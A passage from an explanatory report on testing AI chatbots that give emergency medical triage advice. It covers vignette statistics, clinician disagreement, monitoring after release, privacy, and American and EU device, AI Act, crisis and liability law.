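The four emergency vignettes had 15, 13, 5 and 0 misses out of 16 answers each. These counts give a ρ of about 0.62, so the 64 answers carry about as much information as six independent ones. Treating all 64 as independent gives a 95% range of about 39% to 64% for the miss rate. Three misses in six independent cases would give about 12% to 88%, which is too wide to be very useful.

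Variants are still useful for finding answers that change for no good reason. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of two of these vignettes, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did so for only 7 variants of the asthma case and 9 of the diabetic one. A tester should use the variants to measure this instability and count each vignette once when estimating the failure rate.

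### When clinicians disagree

A test can't fairly mark an answer wrong if competent clinicians would give the same advice. Several clinicians should judge each case separately before they settle on the right disposition. They should include people who do this work by telephone, because hospital doctors are used to having test results.

If physicians disagree about a case, the first thing to check is whether it lacks a fact they need. A study by Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement between physicians, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing fact will sometimes resolve the disagreement, but most of the disagreement in the study had no identifiable cause, so many cases will stay contested.

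When clinicians disagree about a case, the test should accept a range of answers. If three of five clinicians would send a wheezing woman to hospital now and two would have her seen within hours, either answer should pass and "within 48 hours" should fail. Accepting only the majority's answer would mark a system wrong for agreeing with two experienced clinicians. The scale also needs a level for "today", which the ChatGPT Health test lacked. The results should list clear and contested cases separately so that readers can see how much the results depend on the contested ones.

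### Checks after release

Only real conversations can show which emergencies people bring to a system and how they describe them. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find these conversations. If one in a thousand involved an emergency, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten. A company can use a detector with a low threshold to find likely emergencies, but reviewers must also read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag to find the ones it misses. If they find no emergencies in 3,000 of those, up to 0.1% of the rest could still be emergencies, which could mean 40,000 people a day on a service with 40 million daily health users.

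The logs contain the advice but rarely the outcome. With the user's permission, the system could ask the next day whether they went to hospital and what the doctors found. Hospitals, ambulance services and poison centres also see the results of bad advice, as French poison centres did when calls about harmless yoghurt surged. Companies should give these services a direct way to report problems and answer their reports by a set deadline.

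The system should be tested again after every change to the model, its instructions, its search or its stored cards. Suppose the old version passed all 300 cases and the new one fails three. That difference could easily be chance, but clinicians should still examine all three failures before release, because each may be a mistake that real users will encounter. Part of the test should stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise fix the known cases and leave similar ones broken.

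Privacy limits how much a company can check. European data protection law lets a company use health data only with explicit consent or on another specific legal ground. Reviewers can work with conversations stripped of names and addresses, but a detailed account of an illness may still identify someone. The sample will also leave out people who delete their chats or refuse permission, and they may include many of those with suicidal thoughts. Companies should tell users plainly who might read their messages, though this may stop some from asking for help.

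### American medical-device rules

Companies do most of this testing voluntarily. Whether an authority can demand the results depends largely on what the company says its product is for.

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Depending on the device's risk, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before sale. It can also require reports of deaths and serious injuries afterwards. Section 520(o) of the Act excludes some software, as Nixon Peabody's *For 2026 FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) explains. The exclusions include software that advises health professionals who can check the reasons for its advice themselves, and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. Software that tells a relative whether someone's chest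 pain needs an ambulance fits neither of these exclusions.

A product sold for that purpose would therefore probably be a device. A general chatbot can usually avoid the rules because its maker doesn't claim a medical purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement matters legally even though many people use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms.

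*FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA relaxed its policies on both kinds of excluded software in January 2026 without asking for public comment. Under one change, the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). That change doesn't exempt a tool that triages the public. But Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that intended use and marketing still drive the risk of regulation, so a company can lower that risk by changing its claims without changing the product.

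The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes misleading safety claims about any product. It can also order companies to hand over information, as it did in September 2025 when it asked seven how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

### European law

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, or to triage emergency patients. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document its accuracy, allow for human oversight, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. National authorities can demand the documents. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

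Software that spots cardiac arrests in calls to an ambulance service clearly falls under this heading. A general chatbot probably doesn't, because "intended purpose" means the use the provider describes in its instructions and advertising. That might change if the provider added a feature that decides which users to connect to a call handler. The Act places separate duties on the makers of the most powerful general models, including testing and incident reporting, but these concern large-scale risks more than whether an answer about a stroke is right.

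EU device law also depends on the intended purpose. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, which requires an independent body to assess it. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the strictest. A company that openly sells an app in Europe to tell people whether they need an ambulance could well have to meet the class III rules, while a company whose general chatbot gives the same advice may need no assessment at all, because it doesn't state a medical purpose.

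Injured people may soon find it easier to get evidence themselves. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

### Crisis laws in American states

Some American states require chatbots to respond to suicidal users, whatever the product's stated purpose. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have such a protocol and publish it, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year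 how many crisis referrals they made.

A count of referrals doesn't show how many suicidal users the chatbot missed, so California will get less evidence than it needs. The laws also cover only "companions", which may include a general chatbot capable of friendly conversation but probably not a summary on a search page. They don't require a response to choking, stroke or chest pain. A state could extend the approach to these emergencies by requiring chatbots to give a working emergency number and operators to publish the share of emergencies their chatbots miss.

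### Does the law protect people who follow AI guidance?

Every American state has a Good Samaritan law, which protects people who help in an emergency from being sued over honest mistakes, though the details vary. California's protects someone who gives emergency care at the scene, in good faith and without payment, unless they are grossly negligent. The protection doesn't depend on where the helper learned what to do, so a neighbour who gives CPR badly because a chatbot described it badly would probably still be protected, although ignoring a call handler in favour of a chatbot would be harder to defend.

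English law gives less certainty, because the Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015 requires courts to consider whether a person was acting heroically in an emergency but doesn't make that person immune.

The company behind the chatbot is in a weaker legal position than the neighbour because it isn't at the scene and may charge for the service or earn money from advertising. Many states protect 911 call handlers through separate laws, but those cover the public emergency system and its staff. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields American websites from liability for what other people post, may not cover text that a company's own model writes.

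Legislators could give AI companies similar protection, which would weaken their incentive to withhold answers for fear of being sued. But blanket immunity would also remove a reason for companies to test their systems. A narrower law could protect a company only when its system gave current, officially approved first-aid instructions and the company had published its test results.
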